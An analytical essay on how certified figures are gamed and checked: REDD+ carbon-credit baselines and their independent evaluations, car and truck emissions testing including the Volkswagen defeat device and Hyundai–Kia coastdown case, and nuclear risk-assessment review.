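The developer hires and pays the auditor. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strict auditor may damage its reputation by refusing certification, and that competition between auditors leads to shorter audits by less experienced staff. Verra typically collects a fee for each credit, so it also earns more from a high baseline. Auditors may see information that the public doesn't, but they check only whether a project followed Verra's rules, so a baseline that the rules allow will pass even if it is far too high.

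### Building a comparison afterwards

The best-known evaluations use a method called synthetic control, which combines several unprotected areas into one comparison. Suppose the project forest lost 0.5% a year before the project began, while area A lost 0.3% and area B lost 0.7%. An equal mix of A and B also lost 0.5%, so researchers use that mix as the synthetic control. If A later loses 0.5% a year and B loses 1.1%, the mix loses 0.8%, which is the estimate of what the project forest would have lost without the project.

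In general, the estimated saving in year *t* is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢDᵢ*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where *D*(*t*) is the loss in the project area, *Dᵢ*(*t*) is the loss in comparison area *i*, and the weights *wᵢ* are never negative and add up to one. A computer chooses the weights so that the mix resembles the project area before the start date, both in its history of deforestation and in features such as slope and distance to towns. Changes in crop prices or government policy after that date affect the comparison areas too, so the estimate allows for them even if nobody foresaw them.

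Researchers then repeat the calculation for unprotected areas, as if each were a project. They treat a real project's saving as statistically significant only if it stands out from these placebo results.

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 projects with synthetic controls built from rural properties. Four projects had consistently less deforestation than their synthetic controls, and only one of those differences stood out from the placebo results. Eleven of the 12 project baselines put deforestation higher than it was in the synthetic control.

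An honest forecaster could easily have made this mistake. Brazil's government sharply reduced deforestation across the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, so any baseline that extended the earlier trend was too high. The exception was the Suruí project, in an Indigenous territory, where the baseline was lower than the loss in the synthetic control. Its developers had built that baseline from a model of the local economy and landscape, with the residents' participation. The project still failed to keep out illegal loggers and miners.

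The same explanation works less well for the projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia studied in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), because none of these countries had a comparable national fall in deforestation. The study began with 31 sites and dropped five that could not be matched well. The preprint found some evidence of a real reduction in deforestation at six of the remaining 26, and the published version found it at eight. For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported 5.5 million of these, or about 6%.

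*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 52 projects in 12 countries. A minority of sites showed statistically significant reductions, and 19% of the projects met their reported targets.

### Objections to the comparisons

In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), Verra replied that synthetic controls are just another model, and that researchers can pick a convenient one as easily as developers can. Some comparison areas were hundreds of kilometres from the project. Forests on Colombia's Pacific side, for example, were compared with areas in the Amazon and the Andes. Verra also argued that the matching left out farming practices and access to markets.

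Verra's best argument is that past deforestation can't reveal new threats. A project area must be fully forested at the start, so areas with a similar past will tend to be forests that nobody wants to clear. But the developer may have chosen the site because loggers or farmers were about to arrive. West and colleagues tried to allow for such pressure by matching on deforestation within ten kilometres of each project, but a new threat can come from further away.

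Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, reran much of the analysis. For one Congolese project in dense rainforest, three of the four comparison areas were mostly savanna. The whole project area was a logging concession that the project was meant to keep inactive, but none of the comparison areas contained a concession. Mitchard and colleagues also applied two stricter tests of whether the synthetic controls tracked the project sites before the projects began, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the direction of the result at seven sites.

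Mitchard and colleagues also found two errors in how West and colleagues converted their estimates to credits. West and colleagues had compared the estimates with the credits that developers expected instead of the smaller number issued, and had included earlier deforestation in the baselines. Correcting both errors raised the share of credits supported from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues concede "is still far from 100%".

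The reversals are a good reason not to rely on the result for any single project. But the critics also used discretion, setting one pass mark partly by judging which matches looked good. Five of the 11 authors worked for Space Intelligence, a company that supplies data for such projects, and another was an unpaid member of a Verra advisory group. Calyx Global, which rates carbon credits, says in *The REDD controversy* that West and colleagues had followed set rules and rejected sites that did not match.

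The satellite data are a separate problem. The 2023 study used a global map that misses some clearing and marks some standing forest as cleared. If these errors are equally common in the project and comparison areas, then

*measured saving* = *true saving* × (*Rd* − *Rf*)

where *Rd* is the share of real clearing that the map detects and *Rf* is the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks as cleared. In wet forests, the map's creators put *Rd* at 83% and *Rf* at 0.2%, so a true saving of 100 hectares would appear as 83. In dry African woodland, Mitchard and colleagues put them at 19% and 8%, so the same saving would appear as only 11. If the 100 hectares in the earlier example came from a map this poor, the true saving would be about 909 hectares, and the 1,300 hectares credited would be only 43% too many.

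### The replies, and evidence of real gains

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, tested the objection about maps in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026). In 36 project areas, a European Union map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers' own maps showed 0.17%, so the public map was not missing clearing that the developers could see. This only partly answers the objection, because the 2023 study used a different map and developers rarely publish deforestation rates for their reference regions. But evaluations that used the European map also found large over-crediting. That map covers only moist forest, so the objection remains strongest for dry woodland.

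Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, examined the complaint about missing local causes. They asked how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both deforestation and project location to explain the excess credits. The strongest factor they could measure was travel time to the nearest town.

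Of 23 projects with the necessary data, five had claimed less than their estimated saving. A hidden factor as strong as travel time could explain the excess at five of the other 18. A factor three times as strong could explain it at 12 of the 18, leaving six that still claimed too much. Nobody has proposed a factor that strong, but the calculation shows that Verra's objection could be valid for some projects.

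The newer work also reports better results for the projects themselves. Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found less deforestation than in the comparison areas at 36 of them. The difference was statistically significant for only 12 projects, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2023 study. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio was about 4.

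Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that 36 projects had reduced deforestation by an average of 0.26 percentage points a year, and that the 23 with published claims had overstated their savings by a factor of 3.9. The two papers share authors and data, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither supports the view that the projects were worthless, but a company that bought the credits to offset its emissions got much less than it paid for, even where the project reduced deforestation.

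Some of these gains may come from the methods. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, chose 27 placebo projects, areas that resembled real project sites but had no protection scheme. They then matched small patches of each area with similar patches elsewhere, as several of the evaluations do. A perfect method would have shown no saving, but theirs overestimated deforestation by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year, so it would have shown a saving for an ineffective project.

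In the earlier 100,000-hectare example, an error of that size would be 300 hectares, three times the project's estimated saving. That is still much too small to explain the 1,200 excess hectares, and the error makes over-crediting look less severe than it was.

### Site selection and forecasting error

Baselines can be too high even when nobody games them. Conservation schemes tend to be on land that few people want to clear, and a nearby reference region may be easier to reach. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time to a health centre was 26 hours from the project area and 14 hours from the reference region. Swinfield and colleagues found the same pattern across the 17 projects that had published maps of their reference regions. These regions lost 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% in independently matched areas, although the difference was not statistically significant.

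A developer who knows that a forest is safe from clearing can exploit this by choosing it for the project. But the reference region would be just as misleading if the developer had chosen the forest for its wildlife.

Swinfield and colleagues also tried to divide the excess between its causes. At the 17 projects, the certified saving was 0.95% of the forest a year and the independent estimate was 0.18%. Replacing one set of figures at a time, they attributed about 57% of the gap to the choice of reference region and about 78% to forecasting. These shares add up to more than 100% because the developers' maps seem to have detected less clearing, which lowered the baselines. The forecasting share is only a rough figure because it is what was left after the other steps.

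Honest forecasts of deforestation can be very poor. Rau and colleagues tested three simple forecasting rules on their placebo projects, which explained between 13% and 51% of the variation in later deforestation, compared with 85% for matching after the event. But these forecasts were too low on average, by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year, while certified baselines were mostly too high, so the difficulty of forecasting doesn't alone explain why certified baselines erred in that direction.

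This evidence covers only 2011 to 2021, and the same rules would have produced forecasts that were too high in Brazil after 2004. High baselines could also result from selection among honest forecasts, as in Eliasson and Fosgerau's account of road building. A project whose baseline happens to be too high will earn more credits, so investors are more likely to fund it.

### How much the approved methods allow

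*Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) examined the developers' modelling discretion. For four projects that had each used a different approved method, West, Bomfim and Haya built seven alternative baselines per project by applying the main assumptions of all four methods. The table shows the forecast forest loss, in hectares, over each project's first five years.

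| Project | Official baseline | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3,199 | 311 | 8,713 |
| Colombia | 6,428 | 840 | 2,373 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 30,544 | 10,020 | 28,887 |
| Peru | 17,056 | 2,843 | 21,466 |

Much of the variation came from the choice of algorithm for the risk map. Two of the methods require this map, which predicts where in the region forest will be cleared next, and only predicted clearing inside the project's boundary counts towards its baseline. For the Brazilian project, one method gave a baseline of 8,713 hectares with a neural network and 320 with another standard algorithm. For the Peruvian project, the neural network gave the lower figure, 2,843 hectares instead of 11,853. A developer who wants a high baseline therefore has to try both algorithms, much like a bank looking for a low VaR.

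The rules for checking these maps had also weakened. Early versions of the two methods scored a map on how well it reproduced past clearing and required at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape. Later versions tied the minimum to the amount of clearing in the region, which can be very small. In a review of nine projects, the best score was 11.7% and three were below 1%, yet all nine baselines passed. High scores are rare in this kind of modelling, so the original thresholds may have been unrealistic, but a map that scores below 1% gives almost no information about where clearing will happen.

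Developers also estimate how much clearing their projects displace. According to a review that West, Alford-Jones and colleagues cite, the average deductions across 75 projects were 2.6% for clearing by people who moved elsewhere and 4.4% for effects on timber and crop markets. A separate study of the forest sector put average displacement at about 40%, though its estimates ranged from below zero to 100%.

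Of the 28 alternative baselines, 25 were lower than the official one over the first five years, and 23 were lower over the full period. Developers would produce this pattern if they chose the permitted assumptions that gave them higher baselines. However, West, Bomfim and Haya used different deforestation data from the developers and had to fill in steps that the methods describe unclearly. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, funded their work. Their results are better evidence of how much leeway the rules allowed than of what any developer intended.

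Swinfield and colleagues cite other research in which developers tended to choose the approved methods that gave higher estimates of savings. At four projects they checked, one of the approved methods would have given estimates close to the independent ones. So gaming probably explains part of the excess, but nobody has measured how much. As with banks' choices of VaR method, it would help to know whether developers made the most favourable choices when they had the most to gain.

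### Baselines that the registry allocates

In November 2023 Verra released a new method, VM0048, that takes most of these choices away from developers. Independent contractors measure recent deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, and draw one risk map for it. The map determines each project's share of the jurisdiction's expected loss. Calyx Global's *VM0048/REDD analysis pt. 2* compares this total to a single pie that everyone must share.

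Suppose a province has 2 million hectares of forest and has been losing 20,000 a year, or 1%. The baselines of all its projects together cannot exceed 20,000 hectares. If the forest in the earlier example has a slightly lower risk than average on the map, its baseline might be 0.9%, or 900 hectares. With an observed loss of 700 hectares, the project would earn credits for 200 hectares instead of 1,300.

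Developers still choose where to put their projects. Suppose the map assigns a 1% deforestation risk to ten forests whose true risks range from 0.2% to 1.8%. The map is right on average, but a developer who knows the area can register the safest of the ten and earn credits for preventing clearing that was never likely. West, Bomfim and Haya consider the method a substantial improvement but identify this weakness, which checking the map alone would not reveal.

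The method still relies on a forecast. Verra now requires baselines to be revised every six years instead of every ten, but deforestation can change faster than that. Swinfield and colleagues report that forest losses in jurisdictions without a scheme have differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. These errors might cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random, but they won't if governments join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall.

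So far the evidence on the new baselines is indirect. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported that, after major delays, the new methods were still not fully in use. Researchers have good reason to expect less gaming by developers, but they do not yet have a body of results to confirm it.

Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only against comparison areas measured after the event. Developers would not wait longer for credits, because they already wait for someone to measure the loss in the project area. But they could no longer predict how many credits a given amount of protection would earn, which may put off investors. Someone could also damage the comparison forests on purpose to make a project look better, as West and colleagues warned in 2023. And the placebo results suggest a single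 project's credits would still be very uncertain, so buyers would need to spread their purchases over many projects or discount the number of credits.

### Managed forests

The baseline is easier to defend for projects that improve logging than for projects that prevent deforestation. With reduced-impact logging, crews harvest timber with less damage to the surrounding forest. Few loggers in the tropics use these techniques, so a baseline of conventional logging is usually plausible. If the timber supply stays the same, there is also little reason for logging to move elsewhere.

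Better logging also earns developers less money. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues report that it saves 25 to 110 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, while projects that prevent deforestation can claim more than 500. They think this is why so few developers have taken it up. Projects with more credible baselines have therefore attracted less investment than those whose baselines are hardest to check. Certifiers have begun to adopt comparisons made after the event for managed forests and tree planting, but not yet for avoided deforestation.

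## Comparing certified and on-road results: vehicle emissions

Researchers can check a car's official emissions by driving the car and measuring them, but nobody can measure a forest baseline this way. Vehicle testing therefore shows more clearly which checks work and what carmakers did when a check was missing.

### How a carmaker certifies a car

A manufacturer cannot sell a new model without a certificate that the model meets emission limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) describes the main test. The car's wheels turn the rollers of a chassis dynamometer while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the road and air would, and the manufacturer supplies the figures for that resistance.

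These figures come from a coastdown test. A driver takes the car to a high speed on an outdoor track, shifts into neutral and records how quickly it slows. Engineers then fit the resisting force *F* at speed *v* to

*F* = *f*₀ + *f*₁*v* + *f*₂*v*²

Each of the three road-load coefficients roughly corresponds to a different source of resistance. Most of *f*₀ is the rolling resistance of the tyres, *f*₁ covers losses that grow in proportion to speed, and most of *f*₂ is air drag.

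Suppose a 1,400 kg car takes nine seconds to coast from 105 down to 95 km/h. The resisting force is its mass times its deceleration, or about 432 newtons. If the engine turns 25% of the fuel's energy into motion, driving at a steady 100 km/h uses 5.4 litres of petrol per 100 km and emits 123 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. If the same car takes ten seconds to slow, perhaps because of specially prepared tyres, the force is 10% lower and the calculated emissions fall to 111 grams. The effect over a whole test is smaller, because the engine also burns fuel while idling and while accelerating, and braking then wastes the energy used to gain speed.

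An authority that repeats the laboratory test with the manufacturer's coefficients will get the same low result, so to find the error it has to repeat the coastdown test that produced those coefficients.

### Permitted flexibilities under the old European test

Until 2017, new car models in the European Union took an older laboratory test that left testers a lot of freedom. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, list some of the methods carmakers used: removing optional equipment to save weight, taping over seams in the bodywork, taking off side mirrors and over-inflating the tyres. The carmaker also paid the company that ran the test. Because the rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars, this was permissible-assumption gaming, similar to choosing a favourable data window for a risk model.

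The freedom became valuable after 2007, when the EU announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. No carmaker met them at the time. Those that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

Reynaert and Sallee compared official fuel consumption with 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, most of whom drove company cars. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for models released in 2006 to less than 4 litres for those released in 2014. On the road, it fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. The gap grew from about 12% in 1998, when the data begin, to almost 55%. About 65% of the apparent improvement since the limits were introduced was false.

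A gentle test cycle always understates fuel use somewhat, but it can't explain why the gap between certified and on-road fuel use grew, because the cycle stayed the same. Reynaert and Sallee also controlled for the model, the season, the car's age and how far each driver travelled, and the gap still rose by 34 to 46 percentage points, depending on the controls. It rose for all ten brands with the most data.

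Some of the increase may not come from gaming. A system that stops the engine when the car is stationary does save fuel, but it saves more on a test with long stops than on a motorway. A carmaker could install one in good faith and still widen the gap. The gap is therefore only an upper limit on gaming, although the timing of the increase closely fits the new incentive.

### Who gained

Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers probably gained overall from carmakers' gaming of the tests, even though they paid more for fuel than the label indicated. To meet the limits honestly, carmakers would have had to sell fewer of the cars people wanted or charge more for them. Gaming cost them less, and they passed part of the saving on in lower prices. In the simulations, the benefit to buyers from lower prices was about ten times as large as the harm to those who chose the wrong car because of a false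 label.

The effect on buyers depends on the regulation. Without emission limits, gaming hurts them because they pay more for a car that is worse than it looks. The effect on buyers also excludes the wider harm from air pollution and climate change. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, assuming that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage. Governments that tax cars by their official emissions also lost revenue.

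Honest carmakers were also under pressure to game the test. In the simulations, emission limits roughly tripled what a firm gained by being the only one to do so. Buyers had little reason to complain, so consumer pressure was unlikely to fix the test.

### The new test and the on-board meters

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has harder driving and tighter rules, began replacing the old European test in 2017. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, shows the effect of the change. It used records from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel, and readings from the on-board meters that new cars in the EU have had to carry since 2021.

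| Year of registration | Official test | Road data | Gap, combustion cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% | – |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | 37% | – |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' logs | 30% | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' logs | 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | On-board meters | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% | 401% |

The combustion figures include ordinary hybrids. Among cars registered in 2018, the gap between certified and on-road results was nearly three quarters smaller under the new test. The test's harder driving and tighter rules both contributed, but these figures don't show how much each did.

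The jump from 8% to 18% mostly reflects the change of data source. For 2023, the gap was 12% in drivers' logs and 19% in meter data. Company cars tend to have gaps about eight points larger than private ones and make up around 60% of new registrations, but they are rare on Spritmonitor. That would account for about five points of the seven-point difference between the sources. Within each source, the gap grew by only about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023.

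Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* quotes the carmakers' association ACEA objecting to an earlier ICCT estimate based on drivers' logs. ACEA argued that the logs were not fully representative and that on-board meters were the only official source. Those meters have since shown a larger gap between certified and on-road results. ACEA also argued that laboratory tests mainly exist to let customers compare cars. That defence would be reasonable if the gap were the same for every car, but the average gap between 2021 and 2023 ranged from 9% at Toyota to 26% at Renault and Fiat. Driving habits may explain some of this variation, but a buyer comparing the labels could still choose the car that uses more fuel.

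Manufacturers collect much of the meter data, so the meters are not a fully independent check. Falsifying the readings would be risky, however, because any driver can compare a meter with fuel receipts. Member states have also collected readings since 2023. The latest European Environment Agency dataset includes readings from 22 member states and covers about 9 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024.

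Official average emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding battery-electric and other zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or its engine, so its official emissions depend on the utility factor, the share of distance that the test assumes is driven on electricity. Suppose a car emits 160 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. A utility factor of 85% gives official emissions of 24 grams per kilometre. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car actually emits 112 grams per kilometre.

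Owners of plug-in hybrids charge them much less than the rules assume, and the gap is still growing. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, analyses on-board data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. They emitted an average of 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre, compared with an official figure of 24, while conventional cars emitted 169.

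European regulators, not carmakers, wrote the formula that calculates the utility factor from a car's electric range, so the largest gap in the data comes from the regulators' own assumption. Carmakers can still take advantage of it, because a bigger battery lowers the official emissions figure whether or not anyone plugs the car in. According to the Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, plug-in hybrids contribute significantly to meeting the fleet limits.

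Regulators can correct their own assumption, but carmakers may persuade them to wait. The EU planned to lower the utility factors on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed postponing the change until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, as Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports. The Commission said this would give manufacturers time to invest and encourage longer electric ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

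### Hyundai and Kia's coastdown tests

The same group of engineers tested Hyundai and Kia cars for the American market. In 2012 the EPA repeated coastdown tests on production cars from many manufacturers. Several Hyundai and Kia models met more resistance than the companies had reported, in some cases much more.

The EPA then looked at how the companies had tested. They had run coastdowns only in a temperature range where their cars rolled farther, and had prepared the tyres to get better results. In some cases they had relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. They had also picked favourable results from a large number of runs instead of taking the average. Picking the lowest of ten runs would by itself understate the force by about 4.6% on average if the runs scattered around the true force with a standard deviation of 3%.

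This case lies between permitted gaming and falsification. The runs were real, but the government alleged that the method broke the prescribed procedure and that the reported coefficients were wrong. In the consent decree (California Air Resources Board, 2014), the companies denied any violation. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The settlement covered about 1.2 million cars, which would emit 4.75 million tonnes more greenhouse gas than the companies had certified. The companies paid a $100 million penalty, gave up emission credits worth more than $200 million and agreed to about $50 million of corrective work. Giving up the credits only removed the gain. If a carmaker gains $200 million by understating emissions, and would lose that gain and another $150 million if caught, understating is profitable on average unless the EPA has at least a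 57% chance of catching it. Compensation to customers and damage to the brand strengthened the deterrent.

The companies also had to audit their own cars until they had fixed their procedures. The auditors had to be independent of the original testers and could not see the original data, so they had no figure to aim for.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

In a clear case of falsification, Volkswagen concealed how its diesel cars behaved on the road. Those sold in the United States had to meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Their engine software included a defeat device, which recognised a laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and running time. The software ran the exhaust treatment fully during the test and cut it back on the road.

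The ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads, partly hoping to show European regulators that diesels could be clean. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so faulty equipment or unusual roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

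Three cars are a tiny sample, but an error of that size doesn't need a large one.

The road tests did not show why the emissions were so high. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA then said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit. The software was in nearly 500,000 American cars and about 11 million worldwide.

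### When a high figure paid

Carmakers normally want low official emissions. For a short time after the WLTP arrived, some had a reason to want high ones.

The EU had to convert each carmaker's target from the old test to the new one. It did this with the formula

*new target* = *W* × *T* / *N*

where *T* is the carmaker's 2020 target under the old test, *N* is its 2020 average under the old test and *W* is its 2020 average under the WLTP. The targets for 2025 and 2030 would then be percentage cuts from the resulting 2021 level. A higher *W* would therefore loosen targets for a decade.

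Suppose a carmaker exactly meets its old target of 95 grams and its cars average 115 grams under the WLTP. A 15% cut would give it a 2025 target of 97.8 grams. If it declares values 4.5% too high, the target becomes 102.2 grams. The EU's fine is €95 per gram for each car, so the extra 4.4 grams could save the carmaker about €420 per car.

The rules let a carmaker declare a higher emissions figure than it had measured, because nobody had expected carmakers to do so deliberately. In 2018 the European Commission found that declared values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, and as much as 13% above. It also found signs that some testers had switched off fuel-saving systems or started with a depleted battery, which raises the measured figure. Caution could explain a small margin, because a carmaker gets into trouble if its production cars exceed their declared value, but it does not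 explain switching off fuel-saving systems.

The EU responded by tightening the test conditions and using measured rather than declared values to set the starting point for the later targets. A reviewer checking only for figures that were too low would have missed the problem, because the declared values were too high.

### What each check can catch

Europe added on-road tests for nitrogen oxides and particles in 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, but regulators later reduced this to 1.43 times. Authorities also test cars that owners have driven for some time, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a specially prepared prototype.

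| Check | Gaming it can catch | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat laboratory test | Misreported exhaust measurements | Road-load coefficients, software that recognises the test |
| Independent coastdown | Understated road-load coefficients | Software that recognises the laboratory |
| Portable equipment on the road | Software that recognises the laboratory | Driving conditions outside the permitted range |
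| Tests of cars in use | Specially prepared test cars, parts that wear out early | Coefficients and software, unless testers check them separately |
| On-board fuel meters | A growing carbon dioxide gap, whatever its cause | Other pollutants, accuracy of the meter |

Europe's on-road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide, which depends heavily on how people drive. The meters could make up for this, because differences between drivers largely average out over millions of cars. According to the European Environment Agency, European law requires the Commission to publish a method by 31 December 2026 for using real-world data to adjust carmakers' figures from 2030. Díaz and colleagues propose lowering a manufacturer's future targets if the gap between its certified and on-road emissions grows. That would remove much of the benefit of new gaming without requiring proof of intent, but it would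 leave the existing gap in place.

### Simulation tools for trucks

Manufacturers build trucks in thousands of combinations of engine, axle and body, too many to test each one, so regulators calculate truck emissions with their own software. The European Commission's tool is VECTO, and the EPA built a similar one, GEM, for its truck greenhouse-gas standards. The manufacturer measures the components and enters the results, including air drag, tyre rolling resistance, and the engine's fuel use at different speeds and loads. The software then simulates standard journeys.

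Under this arrangement, the manufacturer does not choose the equations, routes or loads, so it cannot try several methods and submit the most favourable. But it still supplies the component data, just as a bank supplies the figures when a regulator runs its own stress-test model. Suppose air drag accounts for 35% of the energy a long-distance truck needs. If the manufacturer understates drag by 10%, VECTO will underestimate the truck's fuel use by about 3.5%, however accurate its equations are.

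European rules also require a road test of finished trucks. Testers measure the turning force at the wheels and the fuel burned, enter the force into VECTO and compare the predicted fuel use with the actual amount. This can expose false engine data but not understated drag, because a truck with more drag needs more force at the wheels, which raises both the predicted and actual fuel use. Checking the drag figure, like checking Hyundai and Kia's coefficients, requires repeating the original measurement.

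The incentives to obtain low VECTO figures are large. The ICCT estimates that, in one hypothetical scenario, the credits Scania built up between 2019 and 2023 could save it about €1.9 billion in penalties. Low figures can also reduce the tolls that a truck's owner pays. Daimler Truck has claimed in court that improper certifications unfairly reduced its market share, although the ICCT notes that nobody has established a link between VECTO figures and sales.

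On-board fuel meters could check the whole calculation. ICCT's *Avoiding a gap between certified and real-world CO2 emissions* (2021) warns that they will do so only if the rules require a specified accuracy on the road, and that regulators first need a reference method to test the meters against.

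## Comparing operators' models with the regulator's own: nuclear risk assessment

Meltdowns are too rare for regulators to check a nuclear plant's calculated accident frequency against actual accidents, the way they can check a truck's calculated fuel use against a meter reading. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore keeps its own risk model of every operating plant, which gives researchers two estimates of each plant's risk, one from the operator and one from the regulator.

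### A small event tree

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with an initiating event, something that disturbs the plant, and follows what could happen next. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two diesel generators, and either can run the pumps that cool the reactor. If both fail, staff can still start a steam-driven pump by hand. If they don't, the fuel overheats and the core is damaged.

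Suppose the grid fails 0.03 times a year, and each of the two generators independently fails 3% of the time. Both then fail by coincidence 0.09% of the time. But contaminated fuel, or a maintenance mistake repeated on both machines, could also disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the probability of this is 0.15%, both generators fail 0.24% of the time in total. Suppose also that the staff fail to start the pump one time in ten.

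| Generators | Staff | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | No action needed | Core safe | 0.0299 |
| Both fail | Start the pump | Core safe | 0.000065 |
| Both fail | Fail to start the pump | Core damage | 0.0000072 |

The last row works out to about once in 139,000 years. A full PRA calculates the core damage frequency by adding up the frequencies of every sequence that ends in core damage, including those that begin with fires, floods and earthquakes. The NRC's goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

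The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the modeller's choices. Leaving out common-cause failure would cut the result by more than 60%. Assuming that staff fail only one time in 100 would cut it by 90%. Plants test their generators regularly, so there are good data on how often one fails, but data on how staff behave in a real emergency of this kind are scarce.

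### Too few accidents to test a model

If core damage occurs at a rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is *e*^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The 99 reactors operating in the United States in 2015 would take about 300 years to reach that total. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years, and the country had one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

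Even a record that long would test only the average across all plants. A plant with a true core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the goal, would still have a 94% chance of running for 60 years without core damage.

Near misses are more common than core damage. In 2016 the NRC identified 63 possible accident precursors, of which 11 exceeded its threshold and none counted as significant. But staff have to calculate how close each event came to core damage with a risk model. Near misses can therefore test parts of a PRA, such as its estimate of how often generators fail, but they are much less useful for testing its estimate of total risk.

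### How the NRC accepts an operator's model

Operators use PRAs to support requests for changes to their licences. A low risk estimate can help justify keeping equipment out of service for longer or inspecting pipes less often, which can save the operator money.

The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, describes how an operator can show that its PRA is good enough. The PRA should meet consensus standards written by two engineering societies, and a team of peer reviewers should check that it does. NRC staff then don't need to review the base model in depth, though they still can if a request is unusual or relies on new methods.

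The standards list what a PRA must include but leave the operator to decide how to meet most requirements. For most uses, the NRC expects a model to match current good practice. A requirement can count as met despite a few failures in the model, provided they are isolated mistakes and the operator corrects them or shows that they don't matter for the request.

The standards also allow an operator to use a PRA before resolving all the reviewers' criticisms, although under Regulatory Guide 1.200 it should assess how the unresolved ones affect its request. An NRC working paper lists problems with how operators document their responses to these criticisms, including some responses that only record disagreement with the reviewers.

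### How independent the reviewers are

Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, reviewers should not judge any part of a PRA that they, or their current immediate supervisor, worked on. This still allows reviewers to have other ties to the operator. Anderson (2018), of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, sent the NRC draft guidance under which the operator approves every member of the review team. Reviewers can come from the operator's other plants, or from contractors currently doing other work for it. According to the draft, absolute independence can be hard to combine with the necessary expertise.

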